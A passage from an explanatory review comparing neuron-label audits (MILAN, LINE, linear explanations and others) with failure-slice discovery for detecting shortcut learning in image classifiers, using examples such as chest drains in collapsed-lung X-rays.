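# Neuron-label audits compared with failure-slice discovery for image classifiers

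## What counts as a failure, and where does each method look for it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog breeds, road signs or diseases visible on an X-ray. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers collect pictures labeled with the right answers (the training set), and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match. They then measure its accuracy on a test set, which usually comes from the same source but contains only pictures that weren't used in training.

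A network can pass that test for the wrong reasons. If an object nearly always appears alongside a class in both the training and test sets, the network can usually get the class right by detecting the object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that accuracy on such a test set cannot show whether the network learned the intended rule or the accidental one. Telling them apart requires pictures that differ systematically from the training data.

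Researchers search a trained classifier for habits of this kind in two main ways. They can describe the network's internal parts in words and look for descriptions of things that should not matter to the task. Or they can work from the outputs, either by grouping the pictures that the classifier gets wrong or by altering pictures and recording how the prediction changes.

### Inside the network

The network's first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the results of the one before. A layer consists of many neurons, which some papers call units. A neuron is a small formula that turns its inputs into a number, called its activation. In the common convolutional design, a neuron repeats its calculation at every position in the picture, so its activation can be high in one corner and low in another. VGG-16, which Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) analyzed in *Understanding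 the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, has 13 convolutional layers, the last with 512 neurons, followed by three layers that combine signals from the whole picture.

The layer just before the answer is the last hidden layer. From its activations the network computes a class score for every class on the list:

class score = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + … + a constant

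Each class's score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just before the output. Each class has its own weights, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) studied a network with 2,048 neurons in this layer. A neuron with a high activation and a large positive weight for a class raises that class's score by the product of the two. The influence of neurons in earlier layers is harder to judge because it passes through all the layers in between.

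### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is visible on a chest X-ray. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and the drain is visible on the X-ray too. A classifier meant to find collapsed lungs should not depend on the drain, because the most important patients to find are those who do not have one yet.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) came across the problem when a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a classifier trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Cases without a drain were very common among the collapsed lungs that the classifier had missed. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains and found that 80% of its collapsed lungs had one.

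The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found a higher AUC for cases with a drain in a second dataset, CheXpert.

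The case has become a standard example. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper on finding groups of errors automatically, opens with it and says that such models make predictions based on the drain. That claim is stronger than what the 2019 team measured, because they didn't remove drains from X-rays to see whether the predictions changed. The team gave several reasons to expect better results on X-rays with drains: these X-rays were more common, their labels were better, and the drain is easy to see. Only the last reason concerns the drain as a cue. The models' reliance on the drain is therefore still an inference, though a very plausible one.

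Researchers still use drains as a test case. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training data built so that 75% of the collapsed lungs have a drain. In its test data, all four combinations of drain and disease are equally common, so the drain alone doesn't help the classifier.

### Spurious features, shortcuts and slices

"Spurious" and "shortcut" are largely synonymous in practice, according to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) criticizes the field for still having no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws the most useful distinction, which is between the data and the model. A spurious correlation is in the data, and a shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

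Neuhaus and colleagues draw finer distinctions, which fit the drain example well. The drain is a correlated feature if it often appears with collapsed lungs but does not imply one. It becomes a spurious feature when the classifier treats it as a sign of the class. A shortcut is the classifier's reliance on a spurious feature to make its prediction. The drain is a harmful spurious feature if it triggers the class even when the class object is absent, as when the classifier labels an X-ray with a drain and two healthy lungs "collapsed lung".

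Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so no measurement of the network can determine it. A drain detector would be useful to a hospital that wanted to count treated patients. Someone who understands the task has to judge whether a feature is spurious, which is one reason both families of methods need people.

A slice is a group of images that share a describable property, such as "collapsed lungs without a drain". Its coherence is how well its images fit one description. A classifier that relied on drains to detect collapsed lungs would do badly on two slices, missing collapsed lungs without drains and labeling normal lungs with drains as collapsed.

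The size of the failure is the performance gap, which Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, define as follows:

performance gap = accuracy on all images of the class − accuracy on the described group

If a classifier recognises 90% of all collapsed lungs but only 70% of those without a drain, the gap is 20 percentage points. Somebody has to choose how large a gap counts as a failure, and a higher threshold reclassifies some failures as ordinary variation. The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a slice with the images outside it instead of with the whole class. If a fifth of the patients in this example have no drain, the classifier must recognise 95% of the others, so the same weakness measures 25 points. Gaps from different papers are therefore not always directly comparable.

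### Two places to start

A neuron-label audit starts from what the classifier represents. For each neuron, the auditor collects its exemplars, the images or image regions that activate it most strongly. A program then writes a neuron label, a word or sentence describing what the exemplars have in common. The best-known labelling system is MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). A person or a keyword search then picks out the labels that are unrelated to the task. In a lung classifier, for example, the auditor might investigate a neuron labelled "thin tubes".

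The audit needs access to the network's activations and a set of images, but it does not need the classifier to make mistakes. It could find a neuron that responds to chest drains even if every collapsed lung in the set had a drain.

Slice discovery takes a trained classifier and a set of labeled images, and searches for coherent groups of images with unusually many errors. A person, or in some systems a program, then describes what the images in each group share. The search can find failures unrelated to shortcuts, since rare subtypes, unreliable labels and faint visual signs also lead to poor performance, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note. But it can only find errors that the classifier makes on the images in the set. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the set has a chest drain, no algorithm can find the classifier's failures on untreated patients, because the set contains none.

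The two approaches differ in what first raises suspicion, which is an odd label in an audit and a cluster of mistakes in slice discovery. Both can use the network's internals. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic search that grouped X-rays by the network's internal activations before comparing error rates.

A second way of working from outputs is to use counterfactual images, which are edited or generated pictures in which one property changes and the rest stays the same. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) use an image generator to add or remove a suspected shortcut in an X-ray, such as a drain or a pacemaker, and then compare the classifier's predictions on the two versions.

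In this form, the method tests a suspicion that someone already has. *OCCAM* (2026) instead proposes the concepts in a picture itself, removes them one at a time and records how the class scores change, without access to the network's internals.

Neuron-label audits and failure-slice discovery developed largely separately, so few studies compare them directly. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) describes the study of internal representations, subgroup comparison, slice discovery and causal testing as parallel traditions that researchers rarely combine in one audit.

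### Representing, relying and erring

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three facts about a classifier as one, when each needs its own evidence. A classifier represents a feature if its activations carry information about whether the feature is present. It relies on the feature if changing the feature changes the prediction. It errs because of the feature if that reliance leads to wrong answers.

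*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes a skin-condition classifier that encoded a lot of information about patients' age and was considerably worse at recognising acne in older patients. Acne is also much more common in the young. These facts make an age shortcut the obvious explanation, but they don't prove that the classifier used one.

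The team trained many versions of the classifier that encoded age more or less strongly, and checked whether the disparity between age groups rose and fell with the encoding. They found no systematic link, but the weak correlation (−0.18, p = 0.07) doesn't rule one out. Still, anyone who had seen only the encoding and the errors would have been far too confident in reporting a shortcut.

A classifier can also rely on the wrong feature without making errors. One that depends on drains will look very accurate in a hospital ward where every patient with a collapsed lung already has one. Neuhaus and colleagues note that spurious features in general need not hurt test performance, but can still cause completely unexpected behaviour when the classifier is used elsewhere.

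A neuron label is at best evidence that a model represents a concept, and a slice is evidence that it makes errors on a group of images, but neither shows that the model relies on the concept. Weng and colleagues say this explicitly about performance gaps, which can result from any other difference between the groups. For instance, patients without a drain might have smaller lung collapses that are harder to see.

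### What would confirm a finding

New images are the natural check on a claimed failure. The algorithm picked the images in a discovered slice for their errors, so accuracy on them will be low even if the description is wrong. Johnson and colleagues therefore gather new images that match the description a person has written, and measure the accuracy gap on those. For a suspected harmful spurious feature, the new images should show the feature without the class object. If the classifier still predicts the class, the result supports the suspicion.

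An edit of the image tests reliance directly. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write the test as a subtraction:

reliance on a cue = class score with the cue − class score without it

A clearly positive result means that the classifier relies on the cue for that picture, even if the predicted class stays the same, since a cue can strongly influence a prediction without deciding it. Wang and Lu discard pairs in which the cue is still visible, the rest of the scene has changed or the editing has left conspicuous traces. Otherwise the score may reflect damage from the edit.

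Ablation tests the inside of the network by switching off a neuron and measuring what the classifier can no longer do. Bau and colleagues switch a neuron off by forcing its output to zero and leaving everything else intact. A change shows that the classifier depends on that neuron. Concluding that it depends on the feature named in the neuron's label also requires the label to be accurate, and the MILAN paper calls such labels partial and potentially noisy. The absence of a change is only weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use the feature, because other neurons may carry the same information.

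### Three yardsticks

A search method is worth using if it finds real shortcuts, raises few false alarms and does not take too much human effort.

Researchers can calculate the share of real shortcuts a method finds only when they planted the shortcuts themselves and know the full list. Nobody knows how many shortcuts an ordinary classifier has, so a study of one can report only a count.

A false alarm is a reported shortcut or failure that does not hold up in an independent test. Acting on one costs money and can do harm. Johnson and colleagues imagine a company that wrongly believes its driving system misses stop signs in snow. The company sends cars out to collect unneeded snowy pictures, and retraining on them may make the system worse elsewhere.

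Human effort includes both reading the labels or slices and checking the findings, and it is easy to underestimate the checking. Street-scene datasets do not usually record which stop signs stood in snow, so someone has to search the pictures for them before anyone can test the company's suspicion.

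## How does an audit by neuron labels work?

A modern network has thousands of neurons, so an auditor needs a program to write the labels. MILAN, the system from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, collects a neuron's exemplars and drafts 50 possible descriptions. It then keeps one that fits the exemplars well but isn't so generic that it could describe any neuron.

### How MILAN writes a label

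MILAN first runs a large set of images through the network and keeps the 15 that activate the neuron most strongly. Because a neuron may respond to only a small part of an image, MILAN marks the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%. In a scene classifier, for example, one neuron was active on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass.

A captioning network then takes the 15 marked images and writes descriptions word by word. It has learned from human examples how probable each next word is. Multiplied together, these probabilities give p(d | E), the estimated probability that a person who saw the exemplars E would write the description d. At each step the program carries forward the 50 most probable partial phrases instead of only the best one, a procedure called beam search. At the end it has 50 candidates, which it ranks by this score:

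score = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability that a person would write the description d, whatever the neuron. A second network estimates it from the text of the human descriptions alone. The team set λ, the weight of this second term, to 0.2.

The second term favours specific descriptions. "Animals" is a reasonable guess for many neurons, so p(d | E) is often high for it, but p(d) is high too. The logarithm of a probability is more negative for smaller probabilities, so subtracting it raises the score more for rarer descriptions.

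Suppose the captioning network gives "animals" a probability of 10% for some neuron and "grass near animals" 8%. "Animals" scores higher on the first term alone. But if people write "animals" for 5% of all neurons and "grass near animals" for only 0.05%, the full scores are −1.70 and −1.01 with natural logarithms, so the more specific description scores higher.

If λ were 0, MILAN would be an ordinary captioning system. If λ were 1, the score would be the pointwise mutual information of description and exemplars, which measures how much more probable the description becomes once the exemplars are known. The team originally used that criterion, but it produced clumsy phrases because it penalises common words such as "the". At 0.2, the bonus for rarer descriptions is modest. A description 100 times rarer than its rival scores higher only if its probability under the captioning network is at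 least about 40% of the rival's.

Both networks learned from descriptions that the team collected for about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, including image classifiers and image generators. For each neuron, three paid online workers looked at its 15 exemplars and each wrote one sentence summarising what the marked regions showed. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned 8 cents for it, so the 60,000 descriptions took roughly 500 hours and $4,800 in pay. This work is needed only once, because MILAN can then label neurons in networks that nobody has annotated.

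MILAN's vocabulary is limited because it learns from these examples. On networks and neurons held out of its training, it used about 1,000 different words, while the human descriptions contain about 4,600. Its labels become vague when a concept is missing from the examples. For instance, it labelled a neuron for sea life "similar color patterns". The example images show everyday objects and places, so an auditor who used MILAN on a chest X-ray classifier should expect many vague labels.

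### An audit for faces

The MILAN team's first audit concerned privacy. ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, contains many people who never agreed to be in it. Other researchers had released a version with blurred faces, along with classifiers trained on it. The team wanted to know whether classifiers trained on blurred faces still develop neurons that respond to faces.

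They labelled neurons in 12 classifiers trained on the blurred photographs and in their counterparts trained on the ordinary ones. Then they searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and checked the exemplars of every matching neuron by hand, because a keyword can match for the wrong reason. In another network, for instance, MILAN labelled a neuron "dog noses", which matches "nose" but doesn't refer to a human face.

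The search found 213 neurons selective for human faces in the ordinary classifiers and 142, only a third fewer, in the classifiers trained on pictures with the faces blurred out. Several of those 142 neurons responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

These counts are probably too low because the team inspected only neurons whose labels contained at least one of the five words. The team also did not test whether any predictions depend on the face neurons.

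### An audit for a planted shortcut

The second audit went further because the team had built the shortcut themselves. They took 10 ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half the images. A classifier trained on these images can often get the answer from this text. The test images had a random, usually wrong, class name in the same corner.

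The classifier, a small standard network called ResNet18, recognised 69.9% of clean test images but only 58.8% of those with random names, so the wrong words lowered its accuracy by 11.1 points.

MILAN labelled 1,024 of the classifier's neurons, and 300 of the labels contained "text", "word" or "letter". The team removed each of these 300 neurons on its own, measured how much accuracy fell on images held back from the training set, and ranked the neurons from least to most important. They then deleted neurons one after another in that order, but not all 300.

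| Classifier | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Random class name in the corner | 58.8% |
| 8 text neurons deleted | Random class name in the corner | 61.9% |
| 13 text neurons deleted | Random class name in the corner | 63.7% |
| Unedited | Clean | 69.9% |

Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 points, recovering a little under half of the loss. But the team chose to stop at 13 by looking at the test images with misleading names. An auditor who did not yet know about the shortcut would have no such images. When the team used only the held-back training images to decide when to stop, they deleted 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points.

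The labels helped somewhat. When the team ranked all the neurons in the same way but ignored the labels, deleting neurons gained less than one point. But with the labels alone, the team had a list of 300 suspect neurons and still needed a measure of importance to find the few whose removal helped.

Their measure was also poorly suited to the purpose. The held-back images came from the same source as the training images, so half of them had the correct name in the corner. A neuron that helped the classifier read those names would raise accuracy on those images, so it would count as important and be among the last to be deleted. This may be one reason the edit recovered so little.

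The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the team had added the text themselves and so knew which words to search for. An auditor with no particular shortcut in mind must read all the labels or find another way to sort them.

The MILAN paper describes one attempt to sort without keywords. A program looked for labels whose words were far apart in meaning, and one of the neurons it found had a label that mentioned both animals and vehicles. This neuron had large weights for the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When the team pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier predicted "amphibian". That prediction was close to correct, because ImageNet's "amphibian" class consists of amphibious vehicles, but the team presented it as a confusion of vehicles with animals.

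### Later labellers

Newer systems differ mainly in where they get their candidate labels and how they choose among them.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels neurons without using human descriptions of them. It relies on CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. The user supplies a set of images and a list of candidate labels, such as the 20,000 most common English words. For each neuron, the program uses a variant of MILAN's score to pick the label that CLIP matches best to the images on which the neuron is active, so it cannot propose a label that is not on the list.

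INVERT needs images that people have already labelled with their contents. For each label, it measures how well the neuron's activation separates images with the label from images without it, and it keeps the label with the highest AUC. It can also join several labels into a logical formula.

Describe-and-Dissect uses three ready-made models in sequence. The first describes cropped regions of the exemplars, and a language model condenses these descriptions into a few candidate labels. An image generator then draws pictures of each candidate, and the program keeps the label whose pictures rank highest by the neuron's activation.

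These systems usually give each neuron a single description, which is a problem for neurons that respond to unrelated things. The MILAN team found one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Linear explanations instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The method fits the weights so that the sum predicts the neuron's activation across many images, including images that activate the neuron only weakly. The concepts come either from the dataset's class labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

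*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels a neuron by proposing and testing concepts in a loop. It starts with the names of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A language model takes these names and their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then draws five pictures of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label.

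For one neuron, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. On average, a concept from the language model scored higher than all the starting names for a quarter of the neurons.

The search can also go wrong because of its starting names. In one test, LINE failed to find a feature related to graduation clothes, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to unrelated starting names. LINE could miss a spurious feature in the same way if the feature resembles none of the classes.

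### When two things always appear together

Labels based on exemplars are least trustworthy when a spurious feature and its class always appear together in the exemplars, because an auditor can't tell from the images which of the two the neuron responds to. These are also the cases where an auditor most needs reliable labels. In the chest X-ray example, all the exemplars of a neuron that responds to drains might show collapsed lungs. A program could reasonably label the neuron "collapsed lung", and the auditor would not investigate it further.

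In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) address this problem by pairing each of the neuron's 30 strongest exemplars with a similar image that activates the neuron less than average. They use CLIP to choose the most similar such image. Whatever the two images share is unlikely to be what the neuron responds to.

The method works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which CLIP represents images and texts. Images with similar content have similar embeddings. From the embedding of each exemplar, the program subtracts the part that it shares with its look-alike:

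adjusted exemplar = exemplar − γ × (similarity of the two) × look-alike

The setting γ ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes the shared part completely. The program then sums the adjusted exemplars, giving more weight to those with higher activation, and chooses the candidate label whose embedding best fits the sum.

One of their cases comes from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activations into a larger number of separate features. Nearly all the images that most strongly activated one feature showed a spider in its web. Other methods labelled the feature "spider" or "garden spider", while the contrastive method labelled it "spider web". Generated pictures of webs activated the feature strongly, and pictures of spiders did not. Someone auditing a spider classifier would have had no reason to suspect a feature labelled "spider".

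An audit would raise a false alarm if a label named the background when the neuron responds to an object. For one neuron in ResNet50, a common image classifier, the same method without the look-alikes chose "resort area", which describes the background. The contrastive version, which includes the look-alikes, chose "thatch palm", a tree that often stands in such places.

Subtraction can remove useful information. The label for an elephant feature became "elephant tree" because the look-alikes were other animals in similar surroundings, so subtracting them removed most of what makes an elephant an animal. Setting γ to 0.5 restored the label "African elephant". The risk is greater for medical images, which tend to look alike. In a test on skin photographs, the exemplars and their look-alikes had an average similarity of 0.96 out of 1, and subtraction at full strength also removed much of the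 useful information.

### Which labeller is strongest now?

No system leads on every test. One benchmark generates pictures of each label and compares the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. LINE clearly outscored CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect on this benchmark, but it has an advantage there because it chooses labels by almost the same procedure that the benchmark uses to grade them. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also used a test without generated pictures, which correlates a neuron's activations on real photographs with how well the label matches each photograph. LINE still came first overall, but Describe-and-Dissect beat it on both networks trained to recognise places.

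Their main comparison leaves out linear explanations, the strongest rival. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid workers to judge whether a described concept was present in images from across a neuron's whole range of activation. Linear explanations did best, ahead of newer systems built on language models. Two members of the team had invented linear explanations, but they had also helped develop CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, which scored lower. Bouanani and colleagues found a similar split on everyday photographs. Their contrastive method produced the labels whose generated pictures activated neurons most, while linear explanations correlated best with activations over the full range.

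For a classifier of everyday photographs, LINE is the best-supported choice when the auditor wants to know what a neuron responds to most strongly. Linear explanations are better when the neuron's weaker responses matter too. LINE may not keep its advantage in medicine, because it needs an image generator that can produce images of the concept. Bouanani and colleagues had no suitable generator for their skin photographs and had to drop the tests that depend on one.

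### What people still have to do

The auditor first has to pick out the suspicious labels. A keyword search takes minutes but finds only labels containing terms the auditor thought to search for. Reading every label is slower but feasible for a small network. Reading the 1,024 labels in the text experiment at five seconds each would take almost an hour and a half.

The auditor must then check the exemplars behind each suspicious label, because some labels are wrong. For example, MILAN labelled one neuron "noodle dishes" although its exemplars included brass instruments. If checking a neuron takes as long as MILAN's paid workers took to describe one, the 300 text neurons would take two and a half hours. Filtering the neurons by importance first would shorten the list considerably.

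Testing for reliance is harder to budget for, because each suspicion needs its own set of images.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, organise these jobs into a procedure that considers each neuron's importance from the start. The auditor writes one list of valid features and one of spurious features for a class. A program uses a model like CLIP to compare each neuron's exemplars with both lists. It also traces the classifier's predictions back through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributed to them. The auditor can then concentrate on neurons that matter for the class and match either the spurious list or neither list.

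The researchers demonstrated the procedure on the class "ox" in a ResNet50 classifier. The valid features included curved horns and a wide muzzle. Some neurons that contributed to "ox" predictions matched none of the concepts initially listed, so the researchers inspected those neurons' exemplars by hand. They found neurons for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. The auditor can add such concepts to the spurious list for the next round. This partly solves the keyword problem, because the auditor doesn't have to think of palm trees in advance, but it adds manual work.

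For the final test, the team generated pictures without oxen that showed a palm tree, an Indian person, a cart, or all three, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. When the generated pictures showed only one of these features, the scores separated the two groups well (AUC above 0.98). When they showed all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes for more than half of them. An auditor who had tested only the palm tree might have dismissed it, so testing suspected features one at a time is not always enough. The comparison leaves out pictures of the same scenes without these features, which the team would need to measure how much each feature adds to the score.

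## Does a neuron label show that the model relies on the feature?

An auditor who flags a neuron labelled "palm tree" in an ox classifier can raise a false alarm for two reasons. The neuron may respond to something else, such as beaches, or it may respond to palm trees but contribute almost nothing to the "ox" score. Checking the label detects only the first problem.

### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

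MILAN labels a neuron from the 15 images that activate it most, which are only 0.03% of a set of 50,000. The neuron is usually also active, though less strongly, on many of the other images, and a label that fits the top 15 perfectly can be wrong about those.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give an example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. A neuron responds to pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

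| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Researchers often test a neuron's label by showing people only the images that activate the neuron most and asking whether the label fits. If a neuron activates on all pictures of pets and nothing else, "animal" gets a perfect score on this test although it is too broad. The reverse test starts from images that fit the label and checks whether they activate the neuron, so "dog" gets a perfect score despite being too narrow. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on overlap, which is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

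An audit can underestimate a neuron's influence if the neuron's label is too narrow. Suppose a neuron in a chest X-ray classifier responds to every tube and wire, but its label is "chest drain". If an auditor edited out only the drains, the other tubes and wires would still activate the neuron.

*SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) supports concentrating on the strongest activations anyway, arguing that only the extreme end of the range carries reliable signals about a concept. The paper studied concept vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that stand for a concept, so the result may not apply to single neurons. If it does, some of the weaker activations are noise that no label could describe, although the network still feeds that noise into its class scores.

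### Testing labels with generated pictures

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on the CoSy benchmark. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) computes two scores from a neuron's activations on generated pictures of the concept the label names and on a control set of ordinary photographs.

One is an AUC, here the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control photograph. The other measures the size of the difference:

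activation difference = (mean on generated pictures − mean on control photographs) ÷ standard deviation on control photographs

The team first tried the scores on output neurons, where the correct label is the class name. In four networks, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. So the benchmark can distinguish correct labels from random ones.

They then tested labels for 50 neurons near the output of each of six networks. The average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, which has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN scored only 0.44 to 0.65, not much better than random labels. In a comparison of layers within one network, all the labelling methods scored lower in the early layers.

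MILAN's result is evidence against relying on its labels, but it probably makes them look worse than they are. An image generator can't draw MILAN's vaguer labels, such as "white areas", well. The averages also obscure useful labels, such as those for text in the experiment with written class names.

CoSy would also score "dog" about as well as "pet" for the pet neuron, because pictures of dogs would strongly activate the neuron and few control photographs would. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scoring methods for this kind of mistake. In one check, they made the concept too narrow by deleting a random half of the marks identifying images that showed it, then looked at whether the score fell. In the other, they made the concept too broad. Only five methods passed both checks, and neither of CoSy's scores was among them.

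A high CoSy score is therefore good evidence that the named thing activates the neuron. It is poor evidence that nothing else does.

### Paying people to check the whole range

Correlation, one of the five methods that passed, compares the neuron's activation on every image with whether the concept is present there, so it penalises labels that are too narrow or too broad. But it requires knowing which images contain the concept, and having workers mark all 50,000 images in a test set for one neuron and one label costs about $600.

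In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a much cheaper way to estimate the correlation. The paper is the revised version of the 2025 crowd study in which linear explanations ranked first.

The team saves money partly by choosing the images carefully. Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of a few hundred images might contain no examples. The team uses SigLIP to guess which images contain the concept, and picks images more often if they are likely to affect the correlation. It then corrects for the uneven sampling by reweighting the images, so one that was ten times as likely to be picked as in a random sample gets a tenth of the weight.

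The rest of the saving comes from handling workers' mistakes better. The workers were wrong about 23% of the time, so most of the images they marked as showing a rare concept would not show it. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. A majority vote of three such workers would still wrongly mark about 6,700.

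The team instead uses the votes to calculate the probability that the concept is present. If the starting assumption is that 5% of images show the concept, two "yes" votes out of three raise the probability to only 15%, and three raise it to 66%. A majority vote would treat both results as "yes". The calculation can also start from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of a flat 5%.

The main study covered 100 neurons in ResNet50 and 100 in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Five labellers each gave every neuron a single-concept label, producing 1,000 neuron-label pairs. Three workers judged each of 180 images per pair. The study cost $2,160, or $2.16 per pair. The team estimates that reaching the same accuracy with random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000. The judging took about 150 hours of work, based on the 15 seconds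 the team allows for a batch of 15 images.

The table gives the average correlations. MAIA is an agent built on a language model.

| Labeller | ResNet50, votes only | Transformer, votes only | ResNet50, votes and SigLIP | Transformer, votes and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanations | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
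| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |

Linear explanations come first in every column, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain. With votes only, it is not statistically significant for either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). It is significant when SigLIP's predictions are included, but the linear explanations were also made with SigLIP, so the two may share mistakes. The lead over both language-model systems, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, is significant in all four columns. The team suggests that those systems produce labels that are too specific, because they use only the strongest activations, and that their quality varies more from neuron to neuron.

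All the scores are low. A label with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Workers' mistakes probably lower the scores somewhat, and a yes-or-no concept can never match a graded activation perfectly. Even so, an auditor shouldn't read a one-phrase label as a full account of what a neuron does.

*Beyond Top Activations* also includes a test similar to an auditor's keyword search. For each class in a dataset that the ResNet50 was not trained on, the team found the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name and measured how well it picked out images of that class. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the average AUC was 0.73, whether the labels came from linear explanations or CLIP-Dissect. Searching by label does find relevant neurons, but a typical one is a mediocre detector of what the auditor searched for.

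Checking a label this way costs $2.16, so an auditor could check 100 suspicious labels for $216. The auditor could also use SigLIP alone, which had only about 15% more error than the human study. Medical images would require expert workers, who would cost much more.

### From an accurate label to the class score

CoSy and the crowd study both examine how the image affects the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* leaves the neuron's effect on the output to future work. A neuron could therefore score perfectly on both tests without influencing any prediction.

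For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the direct effect on a class score is simply activation times weight, and switching the neuron off removes exactly that amount. Whether the prediction changes depends on how the neuron affects the runner-up:

change in the winner's lead = activation × (weight for the winner − weight for the runner-up)

Suppose the palm-tree neuron has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 for "ox", so it adds 0.6 to the "ox" score. If its weight for the runner-up, "water buffalo", is 0.25, it adds 0.5 to that score. Switching the neuron off therefore narrows the lead of "ox" by only 0.1. The neuron raises the "ox" score when there is a palm tree, but it does little to separate "ox" from "water buffalo".

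To test a neuron in an earlier layer, the auditor has to switch it off and run the rest of the network again. If palm trees appear in 2% of the test pictures, a neuron that responds only to palm trees can change overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, even if it decides the prediction every time it is active. So the auditor should measure the effect on pictures that activate the neuron.

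Neurons with similar labels can differ a lot in importance, so MILAN's list of 300 text neurons was of limited use until the team ranked them.

Even if switching off a neuron has a large effect, this doesn't show that the model relies on the labelled feature, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe superposition, in which a single neuron responds to a mixture of patterns, as a basic problem for explaining networks neuron by neuron. If a neuron responds to both dog faces and cupcakes but its label mentions only dog faces, an auditor who switches it off and sees the "cupcake" score fall might conclude that the network uses dog faces to recognise cupcakes.

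Longer labels match a neuron's activations somewhat better. In an automatic test on ResNet50, linear explanations had an average correlation with the neuron's activations of 0.24 when they used a single concept and 0.38 when they used nearly five on average. But with several concepts, the auditor has to work out which one is responsible for the effect on the class score, and switching off the neuron removes all of them together.

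### What sparse autoencoders change

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture before anyone labels it. It learns a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, and rewrites the activations of a layer as a sum:

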